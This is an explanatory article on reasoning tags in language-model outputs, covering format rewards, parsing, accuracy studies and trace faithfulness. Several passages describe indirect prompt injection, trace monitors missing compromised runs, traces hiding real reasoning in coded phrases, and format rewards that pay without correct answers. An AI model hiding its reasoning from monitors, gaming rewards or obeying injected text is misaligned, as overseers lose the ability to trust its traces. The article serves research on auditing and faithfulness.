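# Reasoning tags in model outputs and their effect on accuracy and on the auditing of prompt injection

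## What reasoning tags are and how they enter a model's output

Reasoning tags are markers that separate a large language model's reasoning from its final answer. The model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, then writes the answer. The best-known pair is `<think>` and `</think>`. The text between the tags is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the text after them is the answer segment, which a user or program receives as the result. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made long reasoning before the answer common. Many developers now offer a single model with two modes, thinking on and thinking off, and the model writes a trace only when thinking is on.

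Developers use reasoning tags mainly because they expect better answers. People who audit AI systems hope the trace will show why a model acted as it did, especially whether an instruction hidden in a web page or e-mail influenced it. Both expectations depend on how the tags get into the text.

### One stream of tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything already written. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, a paper on training small models for mathematics, write this next-token distribution as π with parameters θ. The probability of a whole output *o* for a question *q* is then the product over its steps:

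$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here *o<sub>t</sub>* is the token at step *t*, and *o<sub><t</sub>* is all the tokens before it. The formula has no separate term for tags. Depending on the vocabulary, a tag is one dedicated token or a few ordinary ones, and the model predicts it like any other text. The model uses the same weights to generate the trace and then the answer segment.

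In *RFEval*, a benchmark for reasoning traces, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a flawed argument directly after the opening think tag of open models and let each model continue from there. This worked because the token stream does not record who wrote each token, so the planted argument took the place of the model's own reasoning. Closed models did not allow the same edit, so the researchers sent the argument as part of a conversation, and the models often treated it as the user's words.

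### From raw string to answer

Suppose pens cost 2 euros for three, and the question is what twelve pens cost. A model that uses both think tags and answer tags might return the following string, with each tag written as a word in capitals:

```
THINK-OPEN Twelve pens make 4 groups of three. 4 × 2 = 8. THINK-CLOSE ANSWER-OPEN 8 euros ANSWER-CLOSE
```

A parser, the small program that splits such a string, cuts it at THINK-CLOSE. It strips THINK-OPEN from the left part and stores the two sentences about groups of three as the reasoning trace. From the right part, it returns the text between the answer tags, "8 euros", as the result. Many models write no answer tags, so the parser treats everything after their closing think tag as the answer segment. Mathematical benchmarks often use another marker, a typesetting command that draws a box around the final result, so that a grading program can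 compare the result alone.

Model families mark the boundary between reasoning and answer differently. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models label their segments as channels instead of using think tags. Han and colleagues tested twelve open models and needed model-specific tags and string patterns to split each output into reasoning, an optional explanation and an answer.

### Where the tags come from

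The simplest source of reasoning tags is the prompt. Several of the templates that Lu and colleagues collected from open projects include instructions to put the reasoning between think tags, the answer between answer tags and the final result in a box. Some also end with the opening think tag, so the model's own output contains only the closing one. A parser that requires both tags will then fail on a good response.

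Requesting a format in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will use it. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a mixture of thirteen templates, and in one run they rewarded only correct answers. In the samples they read from that run, the model largely ignored the requested formats and wrote free text. Such a small model is a weak test of instruction-following, and larger models comply more readily. Still, the result explains why developers who want tags in every output train models to produce them.

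DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rule-based rewards that the developers added with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

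The accuracy reward checks the result, for example by comparing a boxed number with the known solution. The format reward checks that the reasoning is inside think tags. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score the outputs because its developers had seen models learn to exploit such networks during large-scale training.

R1-Zero learned the format from reward alone. Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added a stage before the reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later revisions cover the model, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on curated examples of long reasoning in clean think tags, then rewarded accuracy, format and consistent language. They sampled outputs from the resulting model, kept the best and combined them with non-reasoning data into a set of about 800,000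 examples for another round of fine-tuning. The released model therefore learned to use the tags from both examples and reward.

With a hosted model, the customer may never see a tag. The model still produces the reasoning and the answer as one sequence, but the provider's server splits it and returns each part in its own field. The reasoning field may hold a summary instead of the full trace, or it may be empty. Some providers also attach a signature to the reasoning, which their servers use to detect later changes. These checks kept Han and colleagues from editing the traces of closed models.

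### How a format reward works

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study that trains models on logic puzzles, includes the code of a typical format reward, adapted from Open-R1, Hugging Face's public reproduction of DeepSeek's method. The function adds 0.25 for each of four tags that occurs exactly once in the output: the opening and closing think tags and the opening and closing answer tags. A second function searches for a think block followed by an answer block and returns the share of the output that this pattern covers. Variants of the pen example would score as follows.

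| Output | Tag count | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All four tags, in order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Closing think tag missing | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answer block before think block | 1.00 | 0 |
| All four tags, nothing between the think tags | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No tags | 0 | 0 |

An output with an empty think block and a wrong answer gets the maximum score from both format functions. A model trained only on the format reward could reach that maximum without solving anything, so developers combine it with a reward for correct answers. Zhao and colleagues give a correct answer 1.0 and weight each format function at 0.05, so a perfectly tagged output earns 0.10 if its answer is wrong and 1.10 if it is right.

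A weight of 0.05 looks too small to teach anything. It works because of the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same question and compares them with one another. Each output *i* receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take four wrong outputs, two of them with perfect tags. The rewards are 0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0, and the advantages come to +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the tagged outputs gain probability although no answer is right. Now let one of the tagged outputs also be correct. The rewards become 1.10, 0.10, 0, 0, and the advantages are roughly +1.7, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Tags around a wrong answer have stopped paying. And once every output in a group carries perfect tags, the format reward adds the same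 amount to each and cancels out.

Models learn to produce the required format quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project in the style of R1-Zero, the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. The survey added that no rigorous experiment had yet shown the format reward to be effective. Lu and colleagues have since run an experiment that partly fills this gap. Without format rewards, accuracy stayed below that of the full method and training collapsed after roughly 1,500 steps, while the full method kept improving past 2,000. Their training mixed many templates, each with its own reward, so the experiment does not show whether a single pair of think tags needs its own reward.

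The size of the format reward also matters, because if accuracy and format each run from 0 to 1 with equal weight, a wrong answer in perfect tags scores the same as a right answer with no tags. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) avoids this tie by capping the format bonus at 0.75, below the 1.0 for a correct answer. Half of the bonus is for a closing think tag and half is for any text after the reasoning. The paper's reward also subtracts 0.6 for an empty think block, 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags, 0.5 for heavy repetition and 0.75 for inventing the user's next message.

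Adding more rules does not always improve results. Lu and colleagues got their best results from simple tag counts. They did not check the order of the tags because the models found the right order without help. A stricter rule, which gave no reward if 70 or more characters followed the boxed answer, caused early collapse and much lower accuracy.

### When the parser fails

The most common problem is a missing closing tag, usually because the output reached a length limit. Zhao and colleagues, for example, capped outputs at 8,192 tokens during training. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches such a cap has written neither a closing tag nor an answer. Depending on its design, a parser will then either return an empty result or show the user the entire unfinished trace as if it were the answer.

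A model can also put its answer in the wrong place. In the pen example, it might write "so the total is 8 euros" inside the think block, close the block and stop. The raw string then contains the right result, but a program that extracts only the answer segment returns nothing. Graders handle this differently. Kazakov and Javat strip the tags and take the last boxed expression anywhere in the output, so a correct result boxed inside the reasoning can still count. A grader that looks only after the closing tag would mark the same output wrong.

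The third common case, an empty think block, parses without error but leaves an auditor with no trace to read. The empty block can be deliberate, as in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose chat template inserts one before the answer to switch thinking off.

An experimenter who counts unparseable outputs as wrong will report a lower accuracy than one who drops them, and the gap grows as questions get harder, because hard questions produce long traces. Han and colleagues drop pairs of outputs with empty, truncated or missing parts, along with anything over 32,768 tokens, and weight their averages by the number of pairs that remain in each task. This is a reasonable choice for a study of traces, but it would inflate a model's score in a study of accuracy.

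### From scratchpads to thinking modes

Reasoning tags predate the models that made them familiar. In 2021 researchers at Google trained language models to write intermediate steps in a tagged "scratchpad" before giving the result of a sum or a short program. In 2022 chain-of-thought prompting obtained similar behaviour without training, either by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt or by adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step". The steps and the answer usually came out as continuous prose, and only the wording showed where the answer began.

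OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model that December. The company had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with open weights and a visible trace between think tags, which outside researchers could read, parse and edit. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, let customers set how many tokens the model could use for thinking. Open-weight models still generally emit the trace in the output itself, while closed models return it through an interface that their provider controls.

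### Prompt injection and the two claims

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone inserts an instruction into a model's input against the wishes of whoever runs or uses the system. The injection is direct when the person typing to the model supplies the instruction, and indirect when a third party plants it in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe, and the author of the recipe page has added a line telling AI systems to end every summary with the word "pineapple", the injection is indirect. It would be direct if the user typed the same line to get round the operator's rules.

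The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the model follows the injected instruction. If the instruction is to end a summary with "pineapple" and 12 out of 100 summaries do, the rate is 12%. Counting these summaries requires only the answer segments.

A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that reads the trace or the actions to detect misbehaviour. The crudest monitor for the recipe would search the trace for "pineapple". It would raise a false alarm whenever the model quoted the line to reject it. It would also miss a run in which the trace contains only reasoning about oven temperatures but the summary still ends with "pineapple".

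That missed run is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace includes the considerations that produced the answer. Nobody can read those considerations directly from a model's billions of numerical values, and Han and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of faithfulness. They instead apply two tests to the text. First, the reasoning and the answer must support the same conclusion, or the output must explain why the conclusion changed. Second, when the researchers insert an argument for a different conclusion, the model's later reasoning or its answer must shift. By these tests, 49.7% of outputs from their twelve open models were unfaithful, mostly because they failed the first. The tests are useful but too narrow for an auditor, because a trace could pass both and still omit the line about pineapple.

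Two claims about reasoning tags can be tested. The first is that separating the reasoning from the answer makes answers more accurate. Comparing a model with thinking on and off cannot establish this by itself, because turning thinking off removes the reasoning along with the tags. A better comparison keeps the reasoning and varies the format. Lu and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind. After training on the mixed templates, their Qwen2.5 model scored about the same whichever template they used to test it. This is evidence against the tags themselves improving accuracy, at least for a model trained on all the formats.

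The other claim is that the separation makes injections easier to audit. This is true only if a monitor with access to the trace catches compromised runs that it would miss from the answers and actions alone, without raising so many false alarms that its warnings are no longer useful. A low attack success rate would not show this, because a model can leave no sign of an injection in its trace whether it resists the injection or obeys it.

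## Why writing the reasoning first can change the answer

Each token a model writes becomes input for the next one, so a trace changes the probabilities from which the model draws its answer. Let *q* be the question, *z* the trace and *a* the answer. With thinking on, the model samples the trace and then the answer:

$$P(z, a \mid q) = P(z \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, z)$$

With thinking off, the model samples its answer $a$ to a question $q$ from $P(a \mid q)$. If it explains itself afterwards, it samples the explanation $z$ from $P(z \mid q, a)$, so the explanation depends on the answer it has already given.

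Writing the reasoning first can change the answer because a language model computes $P(a \mid q)$ and $P(a \mid q, z)$ separately, and its estimate of the first can be poor where its estimate of the second is good. If both estimates were consistent with a single joint distribution over traces and answers, the order would not matter, since that distribution can be factored either way without changing the answer probabilities.

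Writing the reasoning first can change the answer because the model does a limited amount of computation per token. The network passes its input through the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the tokens carry information from one step to the next. (Software usually caches some internal values, but the network could recompute them from the same tokens.) If a problem needs more consecutive operations than one pass can perform, the model has to write intermediate results into the text.

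A model that answers (38 + 47) × 6 − 129 directly has to produce the first digit of 381 from the question alone, which means doing all three operations in one pass. If it reasons first, it can write "38 + 47 = 85", and 85 becomes part of the input. Each remaining step then takes one operation: 85 × 6 = 510, then 510 − 129 = 381. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets all three right about 94% of the time, even if it would rarely guess 381 directly.

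The same dependence can also carry a mistake into the answer. If the model writes 84 instead of 85 and makes no other mistake, it reaches 504 and then 375. The average benefit of reasoning therefore varies by task and model.

### Experiments that reverse the order

If this account is right, asking for the answer before the reasoning should lower accuracy, especially where the answer depends on intermediate results. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, ran an early test of this after noticing that several models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and then gave reasons for that answer. Xie gave four models of that period the same multiple-choice questions twice, asking once for the option in the first sentence and once for the reasoning first. The four test sets had between 447 and 1,531 questions each.

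The results were mixed. On MMLU, a broad exam that includes mathematics and science, writing the reasoning first raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 71.4% to 76.9%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, three of the four models did slightly better when they answered first. Many of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Depending on the model and test set, the reasoning-first and answer-first prompts led to the same option in 66% to 90% of cases.

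Reasoning first can make an answer worse. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked when to watch out for vampires and answered without reasoning, it correctly said that they do not exist. When it reasoned first, it went through vampire folklore step by step and chose "at night". Many of Xie's questions test recall and need few intermediate results, so they are a weak test of the mechanism.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,000 problems in which the answer depends on earlier steps. Each problem has a passage of about 1,000 tokens, with three or four numbers hidden in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model must find the numbers and use them to compute a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. It is prompted to write either the numbers, then the reasoning, then the answer, or the same parts in reverse order.

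The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that writes from left to right, with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. LLaDA starts from a row of blank positions, 256 in this experiment. At each step it predicts a token for every blank but keeps only the prediction it is most confident in. It can therefore fill in the reasoning before the answer, even when the answer comes first in the text. The researchers also ran LLaDA with other rules for choosing which blank to fill.

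| Model and order of filling | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17.0% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26.3% |

Qwen performed much better than LLaDA when it could reason first, but much worse when it could not. The mechanism predicts this result, but the two models also differ in their training and in many other ways. The last row is better evidence because LLaDA's weights stay the same and only the filling order changes. Forcing LLaDA to write from left to right raised its relative loss from 17% to 26%. That is still far below Qwen's loss, perhaps because LLaDA processes all the blank positions at every step, even when it has to fill them in sequence.

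The timing of the answers supports the same explanation. When LLaDA filled its most confident positions first, it completed the answer to a simple addition after about 10 steps and the answer to the hardest formula after about 203. Under the left-to-right rule, it completed both within 14 steps. Even with the later answers, LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

Not all diffusion models keep this advantage. Dream-7B, derived from an ordinary model's weights, fell between Qwen and LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. LLaDA also did worse when it had to fill 256 positions instead of 64. It did worse, too, when the calculation was about as easy as finding the numbers, because its confidence then gave little guidance about what to settle first.

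A prompt can unintentionally make a model answer before it reasons. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told the model to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, it recommended driving in all 100 trials of a verification run. Jo then put the same instruction inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to "lead with specifics". The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In a separate manual test, it opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then concluded, after reasoning, that the user should drive.

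Jo's study is only an illustration, because it tests a single question and its two prompts differ in much more than order. Its trials also ran with extended thinking off. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning trace before the answer, so a user can ask for the conclusion in the answer's first line and the model can still reason first.

### Cutting the trace short

The order experiments show that putting reasoning before the answer can matter, but not which parts of a trace the answer depends on. Early answering is one way to find out. A researcher cuts the trace after some sentence, adds the closing think tag and the beginning of an answer, and lets the model complete it. In the sum above, the model might guess wrongly if the trace is cut after "85", but has only a subtraction left if it is cut after "510".

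Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of each trace. This gave them a series of answers *A<sub>0</sub>*, *A<sub>1</sub>*, …, *A<sub>n</sub>*, where *A<sub>0</sub>* is the answer with no reasoning and *A<sub>n</sub>* the answer after the full trace. The last change of answer comes after sentence

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

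Many changes lasted only a sentence or two, so the researchers also computed a smoothed series that accepts a new answer only once it has held for several sentences. On average over four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change, but the results differed widely between tasks. The middle column below uses the smoothed series, and the right-hand column comes from a separate test in which the researchers stopped the reasoning at a random point very near its start.

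| Task for Qwen3-4B | Queries in which the answer changed | Accuracy lost by stopping near the start |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33% | 15 points |
| Numeric answer | 77% | 60 points |
| Search query | 37% | not measured as accuracy |
| Choice of tool | 1% | not reported |

"Decide early" fairly describes the tool task, where the model almost always named the same tool before any reasoning as after all of it. But in the mathematics task, the answer usually changed, and stopping near the start lowered the score by 60 points. This difference fits the idea that written reasoning helps by supplying intermediate results, which a numeric problem often needs and a choice from a short list of tools may not. In multiple choice, some of the agreement between early and final answers is also due to chance, because a random guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

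Even in mathematics, much of the reasoning came after the answer last changed. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict when the answer had settled. Stopping at that point saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points or less on the multiple-choice and numeric tasks. On three harder benchmarks, the answer changed in 51% to 73% of questions, and between a third and two thirds of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. Some of those tokens may be checks that confirmed the answer. This method counts them as surplus because the answer stayed the same, even though the same checks would have caught a mistake.

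Early answering can also overstate how much a sentence matters. Suppose a model that has written "510" will almost certainly go on to subtract 129. If a researcher cuts the trace before the subtraction and the model then guesses wrongly, the subtraction appears to have decided the answer, although the outcome was nearly certain before it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) address this by having the model write 100 complete continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then comparing the two distributions of final answers. Of the first 100, they count only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one of different meaning, because a paraphrase would show little about whether the sentence mattered.

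The two methods ranked sentences differently when applied to 20 traces that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. Under early answering, sentences that carried out a calculation had the largest effect. Under resampling, the largest effects came from sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, such as by reconsidering an earlier step. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a plan can largely determine a trace's final answer long before the model would answer correctly if forced to stop.

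### Editing the trace

A more direct test of causation is to change the trace, keep the question the same, and check whether the answer follows the changed text. Han and colleagues did this in their benchmark, RFEval, by planting flawed arguments after the opening think tag. Its 7,186 items cover seven tasks, including mathematics, code, legal questions and judgements on research papers. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, each leading to a specific wrong answer, and GPT-5 screened them for plausibility. The researchers kept only cases in which the argument contradicted the conclusion the tested model had reached without it.

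Let *o* be the model's normal output and *o′* its output after the planted argument. The score is

$$RF = \chi(o) \land \chi(o') \land \kappa(o, o')$$

where χ is 1 if an output is consistent or explains its change of conclusion, and κ is 1 if the planted argument shifted the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. An output pair is faithful only if all three are 1.

Suppose the planted text for the sum is "38 + 47 = 75, so the result is 450 − 129 = 321". A model that accepts this and answers 321 is faithful but wrong, while one that continues towards 321 and then answers 381 without comment is unfaithful, although its answer is right. Han and colleagues call the second case a silent correction. The formula also counts an output as unfaithful if the model points out the addition error and returns to 381, because κ is 0 when neither the reasoning nor the answer has moved from the original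 conclusion. An auditor would welcome such an output, so not all of the 49.7% of outputs that fail the benchmark are misleading.

Most of the inconsistencies appeared only after the planted argument, so the planted text usually had some effect, but the model often did not carry it through coherently to the answer. Qwen and R1 models tended to become inconsistent between the new reasoning and the final answer. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small more often became inconsistent at the start, where their own reasoning took over from the planted argument.

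Faithfulness was lowest on tasks where a single error makes the result wrong, at 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, against 70% for legal questions. The researchers suggest that a model must correct an error in a calculation to reach the right answer, and often does so without writing the correction down, whereas a legal argument can reach several defensible conclusions. Model size did not predict faithfulness. Qwen3-32B scored 73%, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5%. Accuracy had no significant relationship with faithfulness once the researchers controlled for model and task.

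Training may have more influence. Han and colleagues compared versions of two 7B models that differed only in their later training. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% for MiMo and from 61% to 51% for Olmo 3. A likely reason is that the usual rewards depend on the format and the final answer, not on whether the trace agrees with that answer. Two model families are too few to generalize from.

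### Tokens as working state

A trace can be necessary for an answer without explaining how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues argue this by treating the tokens as the state of a computation, meaning the information the next step needs. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each loss. The person would write down results to use later, but most of the mental work behind each word would go unwritten, and the words might be private abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

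Their worked example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number is a sum of products of earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A program that writes the numbers one after another needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42. A reader who saw only those numbers could only guess the rule. Another program might compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, which would leave gaps in its record but still give the right answer.

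A third program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42. A reader who takes the written numbers literally gets every one wrong, although the program computes correctly. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model could likewise use a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" as code for something other than reconsideration.

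These examples show that tokens can be useful without meaning what they appear to mean, but they don't show how often this happens in real models. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant traces still gave accurate answers, but these experiments don't show that models write such traces without being trained to. RFEval also provides some evidence that reasoning text is not generally a private code. Another model wrote RFEval's planted arguments in ordinary English, and they usually shifted the reasoning or answer of the model under test, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text had an effect.

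The argument about gaps is harder to answer because it doesn't assume that the trace contains a hidden code. The trace does not record the computation that produces each token. For example, a model might read a web page and then write "the second option looks best". That sentence can be accurate and can affect everything after it, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether a line planted on the page led the model to that choice.

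## How much accuracy reasoning adds, by task and by model

Writing the reasoning first can supply intermediate results that the answer needs, so it should help most on tasks with several steps. Published measurements mostly agree with this, but the effects they report range from gains of more than 60 percentage points to losses. Much of this range comes from differences between tasks and models. The rest comes from researchers measuring different things and calling all of them the benefit of reasoning.

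### Three comparisons

Researchers usually make one of three comparisons. They tell a model that wasn't specially trained to reason either to think step by step or to answer at once. They ask a reasoning model, which always writes a trace, to reason for longer. Or they switch a hybrid model's thinking on and off.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes along with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
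| Ordinary model told to reason or to answer at once | Weights | Prompt wording and token count; the "answer at once" prompt may also suppress reasoning the model does by default |
| Reasoning model asked to reason more | Weights, and the presence of a trace | Token count, sometimes the prompt, and the risk of hitting a length limit |
| Hybrid model with thinking on or off | Weights and question | Token count, chat template, and whatever the developer trained the model to do in each mode |

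Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary model is weaker than any of these, because the two also differ in their training. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) retracts a claim based on such a comparison. Three reasoning models had scored about two points below chat models at emotional support, and an earlier version of the analysis attributed the gap to reasoning. The researchers withdrew the claim after testing 11 pairs, each the same model with thinking on and off, and finding no effect.

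*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) made all three of the comparisons in the table on a single task, with different results. Prompting Llama 3.1 to reason lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. Thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy by about five points. GPT-5 improved as its thinking budget rose from low to high, but by less with each increase. On a second test set, reasoning raised Llama's score from 12.8% to 36.3%. Scores this low probably reflect unusable answers as well as wrong ones, so some of that gain may come from better formatting.

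Token count is the hardest of these factors to separate from reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared two conditions with the same token budget. In one, the model reasoned as usual. In the other, the researchers filled the think block with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to its written solution. They forced a final answer from any run that reached the budget. The runs without thinking were more accurate for the same number of tokens. But a written solution can also contain reasoning steps, so the experiment mostly compares reasoning inside the think block with reasoning outside it.

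### Asking an ordinary model to reason

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of gains by task, predates most hybrid models. It covers 1,218 experiments comparing reasoning prompts with direct answers, drawn from 110 papers at three conferences. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

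The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set. Questions about common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On MMLU, the broad exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

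Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Reasoning helped mostly with carrying out the plan, but a model did better still when it wrote the plan and passed it to a symbolic solver. They did not match the computation used by the two prompts, and they note that a fairer test would let the direct prompt use as much as the reasoning prompt, for instance by combining its answers to several versions of the question.

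A year later, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each model each question 25 times per condition. They used the instruction "Think step by step" in one condition and asked for the answer without any explanation or thinking in another.

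The reasoning prompt generally raised the average accuracy of the five ordinary models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. The prompt made requests take 35% to 600% longer, adding about 5 to 15 seconds.

When the researchers counted only questions that a model got right all 25 times, Sonnet still improved, by 10.1 points, and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions. An average can rise while this stricter score falls, because reasoning makes answers more variable. If reasoning lowers a model's average accuracy on an easy question from 100% to 98%, its chance of getting all 25 attempts right falls to 60%.

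Meincke and colleagues also tried giving no instruction and no required answer format, and many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway. Part of the apparent gain from "Think step by step" therefore comes from comparing it with prompts that forbid reasoning the model would otherwise have done.

For the three reasoning models, the same prompt changed average accuracy by +2.9 points for o3-mini, +3.1 for o4-mini and −3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 seconds. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash got right on all 25 attempts also fell by 26. These models were already trained to reason, so the experiment shows that the extra instruction helped little, but not how accurate they would be without a trace.

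### How large a difference has to be

A change of three points on 198 questions is only six questions, and a single run cannot distinguish it from chance. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 198 questions, the standard error of a score is about 3.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 5.0 points, because both scores have error. At the usual 5% significance level, the difference would have to be about 10 points to be significant.

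Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two conditions question by question. If both conditions use the same questions, the hard ones lower both scores and much of their effect cancels. Suppose reasoning corrects *b* answers and spoils *c*. The gain is then (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with standard error

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If reasoning corrects 13 answers and spoils 7, the gain is again three points, but the standard error falls from 5.0 to 2.2 points. That is still too large to show that reasoning had an effect. If it had none and each of the 20 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

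Repeated runs reduce a different source of error. A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and averaging *K* runs shrinks this part of the variance:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

Here *x* is a question's expected score, and the second term is the average variance of the answers to one question. In Miller's example, expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. On 198 questions, 25 runs would reduce the standard error from 3.6 to 2.1 points. More runs would barely reduce it further, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. An analyst who treated the 4,950 answers as independent would get a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too low.

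Pairing and repetition together make smaller differences detectable than either does alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated that for typical models scoring about 50% on 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference would be 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one and 2 to 4 with both. The Wharton design allows both, so its three-point changes are more informative than the same changes from a single run.

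Paired tests can make apparent gains look much less certain. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking against the best non-reasoning models on five annotation datasets. The reasoning models tended to score slightly higher. But under McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, the differences were significant in only one of four comparison settings, and on only two datasets in that setting.

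### Switching thinking on and off

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, ran six hybrid models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and code. The table gives average output lengths and the difference in average accuracy. (The published averages for Qwen3.5-9B are ten points below the mean of its five scores in both modes, but this does not affect the difference.)

| Model | Tokens, thinking on | Tokens, thinking off | Accuracy gain from thinking |
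|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 26,600 | 14,000 | −6.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16,400 | 5,500 | −1.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19,700 | 800 | +11.9 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 13,500 | 915 | +24.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3,200 | 1,700 | +3.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8,900 | 2,400 | +1.6 points |

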